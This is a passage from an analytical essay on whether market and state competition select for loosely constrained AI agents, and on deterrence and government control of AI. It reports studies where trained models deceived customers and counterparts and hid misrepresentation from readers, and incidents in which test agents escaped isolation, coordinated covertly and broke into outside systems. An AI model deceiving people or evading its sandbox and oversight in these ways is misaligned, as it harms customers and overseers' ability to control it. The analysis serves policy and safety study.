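This suggests that deception contributed little to sales. Even if each of the three extra misleading pitches per thousand had turned a certain loss into a certain win, together they would have added only 0.3 percentage points to Llama's win rate, which rose by 5.9. Nearly all the gain must have come from something else, such as livelier writing, unless the checker missed many misleading pitches. A developer could perhaps have removed the misleading pitches without losing much of the gain, which supports the comparison with dog breeding.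 On social media, Qwen's unsupported figures rose by 3.1 points and its win rate by 7.5, so the unsupported figures could have mattered more there.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of biography. The trained models still won more often. Misrepresentation and populist language rose again, by 18% and 19% in relative terms. But unsupported figures in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. The direction of selection on some traits therefore depended on the audience, as Cowen would expect.

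In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), language models negotiated grocery prices. Before further training, models that knew both sides' price limits often misled the other side, but it didn't help them. When only the seller knew both limits, the buyer still got between 58% and 70% of the available gain, depending on the model. Further training on financial results made the models better bargainers and less honest. Dishonesty may be profitable only for skilled agents, although profit and dishonesty rising together doesn't prove that the lies earned the profit.

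In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents competed for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after seeing how they had done. GPT-4o played the client and saw only what the bidders claimed about themselves. When the rules allowed deception, one model, Qwen3-Max, raised its success rate from 12% to 56% after one rewrite and also lied more. The paper calls deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rival strategies can't displace once it is common, but one rewrite can't establish that. The client also couldn't check references or refuse to hire the same liar again.

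Lying was less clearly profitable in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026). Thirteen models ran competing vending machines over 20 simulated years, usually with four agents in each. Nobody told them to deceive or to be honest. Of the 2,583 emails they sent one another, 12.6% contained false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to collude. About two-thirds of the emails in that 12.6% made false factual claims, many of which may have been mistakes.

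Models that made more money running a business alone were no more likely to send such emails. This is some evidence against a general link between ability and misconduct, but it doesn't show whether misconduct was profitable in the competitive version, which is what selection would act on. The odds of a bad email fell by about 10% every 30 simulated days, and they were 65% higher if the other agent had recently sent one. Agents in a market could therefore settle into honest or dishonest habits depending on how they started.

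Li and colleagues also found 69 emails that looked harmless but came with reasoning summaries showing that the agent knowingly misrepresented something. A buyer choosing agents by their emails alone would have counted all 69 as honest.

Training can also favor good conduct. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) describes a small model that its developers trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behavior. The model scored higher than all the others they compared it with on a measure combining market stability, integrity, welfare and profitability. As a seller it steadied the market, which also helped untrained competitors, and as a guardian against fraud it kept detecting fake sellers even when most of the market was fraudulent. This is domestication much as Boudry and Friederich describe it, since the developers chose the behavior they wanted. A company would need its own reason to pay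 for this training, such as customer demand or pressure from a court.

### How far simulated customers stand in for real ones

El and Zou checked their sales result with people. Thirty-eight participants compared descriptions of 49 products and preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%. This is very close to the simulated result, so GPT-4o mini seems to have been a reasonable guide to people's preferences. The paper's significance test slightly overstates the evidence, because it treats each person's roughly 24 answers as independent.

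But the participants never received a product. A real customer who orders a silicone case and gets a plastic one can return it, leave a bad review and buy elsewhere next time. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabrication. Their simulation also had no regulator and no developer checking the trained model before release. OpenAI's systems blocked training on the election task but had no comparable barrier for sales or social media.

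Simulated customers may become more realistic as more people let AI agents shop for them. El and Zou point out that the simulated buyers used to train a sales model would then be similar to its real customers. But shopping agents could also read thousands of reviews and remember every bad purchase, which the characters in the experiment couldn't do.

Simulations of this kind can show that training for approval can increase misconduct that nobody asked for, but not how large the effect is once returns, reviews and lawsuits work against it, or whether it keeps growing over many generations. Boudry and Friederich's examples from aviation and nuclear power do come from real markets, but regulators had supervised those industries closely for decades.

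### What field data could settle

To settle the dispute, researchers would need to know whether deployed loose designs leave more successors than strict ones of similar price and ability. They would have to count the renewals, copies and modified versions of each design, and measure its looseness separately. The measurement would have to be covert, because an agent that recognises an inspection may behave better during it.

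The surveys would be large but feasible. In the two-design example, the share of agents with the loose design rises from 5% to 5.47% in the first three months. Researchers would need to test about 35,000 agents at the start and another 35,000 at the end to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that rise. Over a full year the share reaches 7.2%, and about 1,900 agents each time would be enough. A rising share wouldn't prove that buyers prefer loose designs, since careless retraining could also cause it. To tell these causes apart, researchers would need records of which designs customers kept and copied.

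Developers already hold some of the most useful evidence. Before releasing an update, they often compare it with the old version on real users, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Records of these comparisons would show how often users preferred a version that safety testers had flagged, and how often the company released it anyway. Boudry and Friederich's view of developers as breeders would be more plausible if companies regularly gave up popularity to avoid misconduct. If they did so mainly after public embarrassment, Hendrycks's account would be more plausible.

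Changes in the law would provide another test. If one country made companies liable for their agents and a similar country didn't, researchers could compare how quickly loose designs spread in each. They could also track whether customers leave after learning that their agent has broken the law for them. If many did, that would support Cowen's view that people don't want ruthless assistants. It would be strong evidence for Hendrycks's view if they stayed or asked for the same agent with better concealment.

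Almost all of this evidence would come from commercial agents. Armies and intelligence agencies are unlikely to publish which hacking agents they renewed and why, so the dispute would remain open for their agents, where rivalry between states influences selection most directly.

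## Whether governments control the companies and the agents

Under MAIM, governments threaten each other. But private companies build most of the advanced AI systems, and armies, ministries and businesses decide which agents to run. Whether the threats affect those agents depends on who can make whom stop. A government may or may not be able to stop a company, a company may or may not be able to stop its agents, and citizens may or may not be able to stop their government. Deterrence and the curbing of selection need different things from these three kinds of control:

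| Who controls whom | Does deterrence need it? | Does curbing selection need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Governments over AI companies | Not for sabotage, but a government needs it to promise that its companies will stop | Yes, to penalise loose designs or keep them off the market |
| Companies over their agents | Partly, because a company without it can cross a red line it meant to respect | Yes, to withdraw or repair loose designs |
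| Citizens over a government that runs on AI | Probably not, since dictatorships also fear losses | Yes, in the long run, because the law has to protect people who have little to offer the state |

### Threats and promises

For deterrence to work, a state has to believe both that crossing the red line will bring sabotage and that staying behind it will not. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals, quotes Thomas Schelling's remark that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

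The threat of sabotage doesn't require the target government to control the companies or their agents. If foreign hackers ruin a training run at an American company, the run is lost whether or not Washington could have legally stopped it. The company may even hold back to avoid losing an expensive datacentre, or it might carry on because it expects its government to protect it.

A promise of restraint is harder to keep when a government cannot control its companies. Suppose China offers to leave American datacentres alone as long as no American developer starts an intelligence recursion. A president with no legal power to stop developers could accept, but could not ensure that they complied. If one company went ahead anyway, the United States would have broken its promise, although nobody in its government chose to.

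China might not believe that explanation. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that played the board game Go better than any human. The Chinese researchers consistently linked the company's abilities to American state power. A government could therefore be blamed for a project it had no way of stopping.

### What governments can do to companies

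The United States has shown that it can take a model off the market overnight. On 12 June 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, he threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that night. The company believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

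The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. OpenAI also delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

This would only partly reassure a rival worried about recursion. Lutnick used export law, which governs who may receive a technology, and his order concerned access to two finished models. Recursion would take place inside a company before it had anything new to sell. A secretary who imposes a restriction by letter can also withdraw it by letter, so the episode shows that the government has power over the companies but does not commit it to using that power. Anthropic objected too, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls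 AI models over US security concerns*. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

Congress has not created one. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on 2 December that states were still acting in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation. The main rules in the EU, the American states and China stood as follows in early December:

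| Rules | In force | Main demands on developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Outside testing of very capable models, monitoring after release, incident reports |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Published safety framework, whistleblower protection, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Registration and a published safety framework for large developers, incident reports within 72 hours |
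| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar to California's, plus independent audits |
| China's measures on generative AI | Since August 2023 | Security assessment and registration for public services that could sway opinion |

The penalties vary. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts New York's maximum fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so even the smallest would risk at most 0.6% of a year's revenue for a repeat violation. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its annual revenue.

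The European Commission can also act against the model itself. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a spokesman as saying on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". A recall is one of the few penalties severe enough to reverse selection for loose designs when inspectors catch only a small share of them.

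None of these laws was written with the insurance company's choice of agent in mind. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York regulates developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and buying an ordinary AI application doesn't make a business one of them. The American state laws mostly require plans and reports about very large dangers. An agent that hides its employer's illegal waste dumping would probably never appear in those plans or reports.

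The European rules have a different gap, because they apply to models on the market and lawyers dispute whether they also cover an accident during a company's own tests, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. Punto Informatico expects this reading to lead to legal fights, in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

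Enforcement has barely begun. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent those requests on 24 August. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans formal proceedings against both companies, though perhaps not until January. The Commission confirms only that it has asked questions. Proceedings could anger President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American firms.

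Governments have their clearest powers over models that have reached customers. These powers are better suited to curbing selection among deployed agents than to deterrence, which concerns unfinished projects. In a modest exception, New York will require large developers to submit summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Congress may add another exception. Democrats won both houses in November, and Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), her Republican co-author had not signed on to the changes.

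The White House has mostly pushed the other way. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House wrote to Utah's senate leader in February to oppose a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports, and that the bill then died in the senate. The administration prefers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the results.

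The accord addresses one form of looseness, because its controls are meant to keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. But Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding". At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A foreign government can check whether they meet those dates, but it can't treat the accord as a guarantee, because a company can abandon it without breaking any law.

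China's government has more control over its companies. In 2021 its internet regulator ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing service Didi within days of the company's listing in New York. In July 2026, when new rules on humanlike AI services were about to take effect, the *South China Morning Post* reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable their customers' humanlike agents, an example of the supply lever applied to agents already in use. But the 2023 measures exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so they also don't cover a laboratory's internal work. Any promise about that work would depend on the government's informal power, which foreigners can't easily observe.

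### What companies can do to their agents

A government that can stop a company gains little if the company can't stop its own AI agents. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, agents that it meant to keep isolated reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to want mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked.

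The attack took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). By then the attack had been over for a week, too late for an off-switch to stop it.

Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had entered other organizations' systems (Hardwareluxx, *Hugging-Face-Hack*). Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said in November that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). A rule requiring companies to report incidents within 72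 hours helps only with incidents that someone has noticed.

In these tests, agents pursued a score by means their developer hadn't allowed, which is much like looseness. The tests don't show how agents behave for customers or whether customers reward such behavior. But if training rewarded the score, it could favor loose designs before any customer had a choice.

The companies did pause some of their own work. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic suspended outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These pauses were short, and no government ordered them. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past restrictions on internet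 access and questioned an outside chatbot. A much broader pause followed, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening because it controlled access to the model. It couldn't have done so if customers had downloaded copies. Even when a company controls a model, switching it off causes more disruption as more people rely on it. Anthropic objected to recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and Hendrycks had predicted that designs entangled in daily operations would be hard to remove. Competition also makes agents harder to stop, because customers who lose one may switch to a rival's.

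### Whether a government run on AI would answer to its citizens

Laws against loose agents also need a government that cares about the people those agents harm. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can't be assumed. States, economies and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and it has to keep them willing to cooperate. Voting matters, but so does the ability of workers to strike, officials to refuse an order and soldiers to decline to fire on a crowd.

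As AI takes over people's jobs, including policing, the government needs its people less. It can tax the companies that run AI instead of wages, and automated police don't refuse orders. People could keep the vote but have less influence through it. This can happen without any AI rebelling, and each step may look like an improvement in public services.

Kulveit and colleagues also think that the losses would spread from one system to another. Companies that no longer depended on workers would have more money to influence politics, and a government that depended on those companies would have less reason to resist. A country that refused to automate would fall behind the others. Hendrycks's story describes the same trap, but here citizens lose control as well as managers.

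Patell and Guest give a small example while discussing another subject. A bill introduced in the US Senate in 2014 would have required consultation with Congress over any "significant armed conflict", which it defined as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. Legislators wrote this definition on the assumption that wars need people, but a surprise attack by autonomous weapons might involve no soldiers and take an afternoon.

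Oil states offer some historical evidence about governments that don't need to tax their citizens. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) found that countries dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals didn't generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. But even the richest oil state needs people to staff its army and ministries, which is a check on its government that AI could remove.

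People who doubt the argument often reply that citizens could use AI too. Trustworthy assistants could help them follow what their government does, organize and vote well, and taxes on AI companies could support people without jobs. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit compares some of these replies to a shell game, in which the pea is always under another cup. The doubters rely on the state to protect people in the economy, but when asked what will keep the state honest, they point to something else that also depends on people being useful.

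This argument is a good answer to anyone who relies on a single safeguard, but it doesn't prove that all the safeguards will fail together. Retired people, for example, do little paid work but keep a great deal of influence in most democracies because they vote. It is much less clear whether they would keep that influence if the officials who count the votes and enforce the results were replaced by automation.

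Deterrence between states could survive if governments came to depend on AI revenue. Such a government would have more to lose from an attack on its datacentres, so MAIM might restrain it more effectively. But it would have less reason to punish agents that harm ordinary people.

### Whose rivalry drives deployment

Governments also have to want to use their control. Hendrycks argues that commanders and managers both delegate to AI because they fear their competitors, but a truce between states would reassure only some of them.

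In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when it will hold back a dangerous model. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Its closest competitors include the American companies OpenAI and Google, so an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not by itself give Anthropic that lead.

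In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to only the first proposal without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match that commitment, and Elon Musk publicly agreed with Amodei. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

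An agreement among companies to slow down together could also look like a cartel. Baker Botts reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, has warned against letting companies use safety as an excuse for rules that keep competitors out. Companies that wanted to slow down together would therefore probably need the government's approval.

They are unlikely to get much of it soon. Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and the Associated Press reported that he vowed never to "stifle" AI. In October he set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) quotes its stated purpose as ensuring that America "continues to lead the World". Deterrence could help most here, by weakening the case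 for sparing companies from regulation.

But fear of China doesn't explain everything Washington does. Lau and colleagues describe how, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell its H200 AI chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. A government that cared only about winning the race would hardly have approved the sales. Companies also influence the government, and they would keep that influence if the race ended.

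Military demand seems to be a small part of AI companies' business. Patell and Guest mention Pentagon awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. Even if a company received that much in a single year, it would be less than half the revenue at which New York classifies a developer as large. Armies are much more important customers for drones and hacking agents, which MAIM does not cover.

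Ending the superintelligence race would therefore not end the rivalry among developers or among their customers. As a rough illustration, suppose that in the two-design example, 7 points of the loose designs' 10% advantage come from commercial competition and 3 from competition between states. Without those 3 points, loose designs would take about 11 years to reach half the market, instead of 7.7. A penalty would have to cut their spread by more than 6.5%, instead of 9%, to reverse selection. Legislators would have an easier task, but selection would still favor loose designs until legislators acted.

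### Whether a government could prove restraint

Even a government that controlled its companies and wanted to hold them back would have to convince its rivals that it was doing so. Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* addresses the related problem of how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, even if it gained the ability.

Their appendices model this as a game. One state is about to gain overwhelming power through AI. It is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival doesn't know which. The rival can start a war now, at a cost to both, or wait. If it waits, an aggressive state gains V by exploiting its power, and a restrained one gains nothing.

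Now suppose the powerful state makes a public promise and would lose reputation worth m by breaking it. An aggressive state keeps the promise only if m is at least as large as V, its gain from exploiting its power. If V is 100 and m is 20, it breaks the promise and still comes out 80 ahead. Spending money in advance to look sincere works even less well, because the money is gone whatever the state does later. If the state spends 20, it ends up with 80 by exploiting its power and minus 20 by holding back. The gap is still 100, so its incentive to exploit its power hasn't changed, and an aggressive state would gladly spend the 20 to avoid a war and then attack.

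A state that no longer needs anyone's goodwill may also stop caring about its reputation, and later leaders may want things that today's leaders don't. Patell and Guest therefore look for penalties that would still hurt. One idea is to keep many American AI chips in a country that the United States doesn't control. American companies could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its promise. This works like the collateral proposed for individual agents. Patell and Guest admit that such ideas are far outside current politics, though they think weaker measures might be enough if rivals are merely uncertain about American intentions.

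All this concerns how a government would use its power. Patell and Guest explicitly leave out the option of not developing the AI. A government could follow their advice fully while its companies kept racing and its insurers kept buying loosely constrained agents. Following the advice would reduce selection pressure indirectly, since frightened rivals might otherwise rush to deploy their own agents.

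Their discussion of verification is more useful for the promise that MAIM requires. A rival would need to know that the AI systems it can see lack the dangerous abilities or tendencies, and that no powerful systems are hidden from it. Ruling out hidden systems might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the whole country. A government that could do this would already control its AI companies much more closely than Washington does now. It could then put its limits into a statute, which a later president would find harder to drop than a letter from the commerce secretary.

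Patell and Guest also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want their AI to behave. A government could also counter looseness by requiring specifications that tell agents to obey the law even when nobody is looking. But developers can't yet make models follow their specifications reliably, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo much of the training.

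The limits would also have to survive each new generation. If AIs help to design their successors, each system would have to refuse to build one without the same limits, which Patell and Guest expect to be extremely hard to achieve. Even small leaks would add up, as in the two-design example. A foreign inspector who checked this year's models would also learn little about next year's.

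## Whether a threat of sabotage can reach deployed agents

A government that doubts its rival's promises can still use threats. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling distinguishes two ways of using military strength. A strong enough country can take what it wants or disable what it fears, whatever the other side thinks. To get its way by threatening harm, it must influence another government's choice. It must know what that government values, make clear which behavior will bring the harm, and assure it that other behavior won't.

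MAIM relies on both force and threat. Sabotaging a training run is force, but the hope is that the prospect of sabotage will stop anyone from starting the run. For that to work, the threatening state must be able to see and hit its target. The threatened state must know where the red line is, believe the threat, and expect to be safe if it stays behind the line. The checklist in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* is similar, but it leaves out the assurance of safety and adds that the penalty must outweigh what the threatened state hopes to gain.

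### A large training project

Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier AI projects are easy to find and damage. These projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in datacentres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Most AI companies have lax security, and the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years.

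Soon after the 2025 paper appeared, three analysts at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, disputed this in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Michael Mazarr restates their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that neither would have intelligence reliable enough to justify starting a war.

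MIRI expects sabotage to delay projects rather than stop them. Developers watch training closely and can go back to a saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have. In tabletop exercises, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides slowed down but neither stopped, though MIRI admits the sample is small.

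The threat of a delay may not deter anyone. Rehman and colleagues point out that a state which halts its own program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged. Suppose that success is worth 100 to a government, sabotage works nine times in ten, and failure means a loss of 5. Trying is then worth 5.5 on average (a tenth of 100, minus nine-tenths of 5), while stopping is worth nothing. The government will try unless it would lose more than about 11 by failing. MIRI concludes that the threat would probably have to include punishment beyond the project itself, which is more dangerous to carry out.

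Hendrycks and Khoja reply that slowing a determined state is already useful. A state that fortifies its datacentres, refuses inspection and ignores milder sabotage also reveals its intentions, which would help its rivals justify stronger measures. This is a good answer if the aim is to slow a race, but it doesn't show that the state would choose not to race, although they doubt that any state would persist if it expected such a response.

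The proposed red line is an intelligence recursion. MIRI considers this too late, since a model that is very good at ordinary programming is already close to one that can do AI research, and developers can improve a model considerably after training it. MIRI thinks the last step might take days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, and that states could agree on earlier lines once they had inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because states are supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, yet they need inspections to know when the threat applies.

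Part of the reply is that deterrence can work with vague lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested this by taking down the US power grid. Wildeford and his co-author Oscar Delaney cite a similar American warning from 2018 to argue that China's threat to sabotage an American AI project by cyberattack is hard to believe, because carrying it out would risk nuclear retaliation. Both points can be right, since the vague American threat may deter China from sabotage.

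Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and find four of them missing from MAIM and the other three doubtful. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM isn't retaliation, so a saboteur doesn't need weapons that survive a first strike. Nor does the victim need to be able to identify the saboteur, because the risk of losing the project deters either way. This reply addresses two or three of the seven features, but not the missing red line or the difficulty of seeing a rival's progress. According to a guest essay on observability in AI Frontiers, MAIM's proponents underestimate the second problem.

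Some threats are easier to believe than others. Schelling notes in *The Art of Commitment* that people expect a country to defend its own soil, even hopelessly, whereas many other territories aren't worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja treat a threat against a rival's superintelligence as similarly easy to believe. They say Russia would take no comfort from American promises to use one peacefully. But an American datacentre is on American soil, so people would also expect the United States to defend it.

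A state that stays behind the line should also be safe from attack. Rehman and colleagues feared that rivals would watch each other with near-paranoid intensity and end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A state could then comply and still be attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs raise the risk of war, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They think inspections and agreed steps of escalation make mistakes less likely.

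In his December 2025 review, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument for MAIM into three claims and estimates how likely each is if the earlier ones are true. He assumes that the United States leads in AI and China threatens sabotage.

| Claim | Estimate | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% | A small lead could grow quickly once AI does the research | Nuclear arsenals would be hard to disable completely |
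| China will then attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months | 60% | It won't trust the United States to respect its sovereignty | It will fear escalation |
| The United States will back down rather than risk a world war | 60% | Its public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | Developers could go underground or spread training over many sites |

Multiplying the estimates gives about 25%. On Delaney's own definitions, a six-month delay is more likely, at about 42%, because the second claim already includes the delay, while the 25% figure also requires the United States to give way. In many of these cases China would have attacked, so the threat would have failed as a deterrent and force would have caused the delay.

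A six-month delay also does little good if nobody uses the time. In the two-design example with no penalty, delaying a recursion from the end of year three to the middle of year four means that loose designs have about 17% of the market when it begins, instead of 14%.

### Millions of agents at work

An insurer's claims agent may run in a datacentre alongside thousands of other companies' software, or on a computer in the insurer's own office. If RAND's analysts are right that a few hundred large installations are already too many to hit, a state could not hope to hit all the places where such agents run.

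Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want rivals to spare datacentres that merely run consumer AI services, and inspections would help rivals tell these apart from a datacentre running a recursion. The exemption is partly humane, but it also supplies the assurance that Schelling says a threat needs. A government can accept a limit on recursion because its hospitals and shops will keep their AI if it complies. If rivals threatened ordinary services too, compliance would protect very little, and every state would have reason to hide and fortify its computers. MAIM's proponents therefore can't extend the threat to deployed agents without losing one of the things that might make it tolerable.

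Sabotage would also not reduce the selection pressure toward loose designs. An attack that destroyed a fifth of all the agents in the two-design example would destroy a fifth of the loose ones and a fifth of the strict ones. Loose designs would still have 5% of the market and would still spread 10% faster. In the terms of Price's equation, being in a bombed datacentre does not covary with being loose. The attack might even make agents more careless, because computing would become scarcer, and in the simulated token market pressure to economize on words produced careless agents.

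To threaten loose agents specifically, a foreign government would have to recognise them, which their own buyers often can't do. It would also have to decide how many are too many. A limit of zero wouldn't work, because even a country with excellent laws would always exceed it. In the example, 2% of agents are still loose after 31 generations of a penalty strong enough to reverse selection, or 20% with careless retraining. The country's government therefore couldn't escape the threat by improving its laws.

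The threat would also be hard to believe, because few governments would risk a war over AI agents mis-selling insurance in a rival country. Some might welcome the spread of dishonest software in a competitor's economy.

If one country's agents broke into another's power grid, the existing threats against cyberattacks would presumably apply, which gives governments a reason to keep their companies' agents from doing it. So ordinary deterrence may discourage attacks this dangerous, but it does much less about smaller intrusions that never come near provoking a military response. Wildeford and Delaney also ask whom a state should punish when a swarm of agents with no clear operator attacks it. Hendrycks and Khoja's answer that sabotage deters without attribution doesn't help here, because the state knows of no project to sabotage.

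### Salami tactics without a slicer

In the late 1940s the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi boasted that he had defeated his rivals by getting them to abandon one part of their own party after another, "cutting them off like slices of salami". *Salami Tactics* (2021), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, traces the term to him and describes how Schelling applied it to the Cold War. An intruder starts on a scale too small to provoke a reaction and expands gradually, so it never presents the sudden challenge that the other side has committed itself to answer.

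The standard worry about Berlin was that the Soviet Union might take it in small steps. It might move a division towards the city after a border incident, then close a road for repairs, then offer to feed the inhabitants. Each step could look like a matter for diplomats, but by the end the Soviets would control the city. The West stationed several thousand soldiers there to prevent this. They couldn't have held Berlin, but the Soviets would have had to kill them to take it, and the West couldn't have overlooked that.

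AI projects can also advance in small steps. Delaney imagines the United States slowly adding computing power and enlarging its training runs without ever giving China a clear reason to act. Claude's growing share of Anthropic's research is the sort of gradual change that would make a red line hard to apply. Claude leading 26% of the work is well short of a recursion, but it isn't obvious that a rival should attack when the share reaches 60% or 90%.

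Delaney also argues that a vague threat can still deter. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a member shoots it down, and he thinks Russia would be bolder if it expected no response at all. Hendrycks and Khoja add that early, mild sabotage can show a rival that it has gone too far. They also point out that much of the law relies on similarly vague words, such as "reasonable". But courts eventually decide what was reasonable, and two rival great powers have no court that both would obey.

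Erosion of control is harder still to deter because nobody plans it. Like Rákosi, a government that enlarges its training runs step by step acts deliberately, so a threat can change its plans. But when one firm stops checking its agent's work in March and another gives its agent a bank account in June, neither is trying to get past a red line, and no leader could reverse the trend by abandoning a plan.

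In the two-design example, a rival would have little to react to. Loose designs never gain more than about 2.4 percentage points of market share in a quarter, so if the rival drew its line at half the market, the quarter in which they crossed it would look like any other. A survey of 1,900 agents has a margin of error of about 2.2 points when the share is near half, so it couldn't reliably tell that quarter from the one before.

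A treaty could provide something like the Berlin garrison by fixing a response in advance. If surveys found more than, say, 10% of a country's tested agents breaking the law, that country would have to admit inspectors or suspend certain uses. Because the response would be mild, states might carry it out. But they would be enforcing an agreement, with no need to threaten a datacentre.

### Open models and shared customers

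Once a developer has published a model's weights, threatening the developer achieves nothing, because the developer can't take the model back. The threat therefore doesn't meet Schelling's condition that compliance must bring safety.

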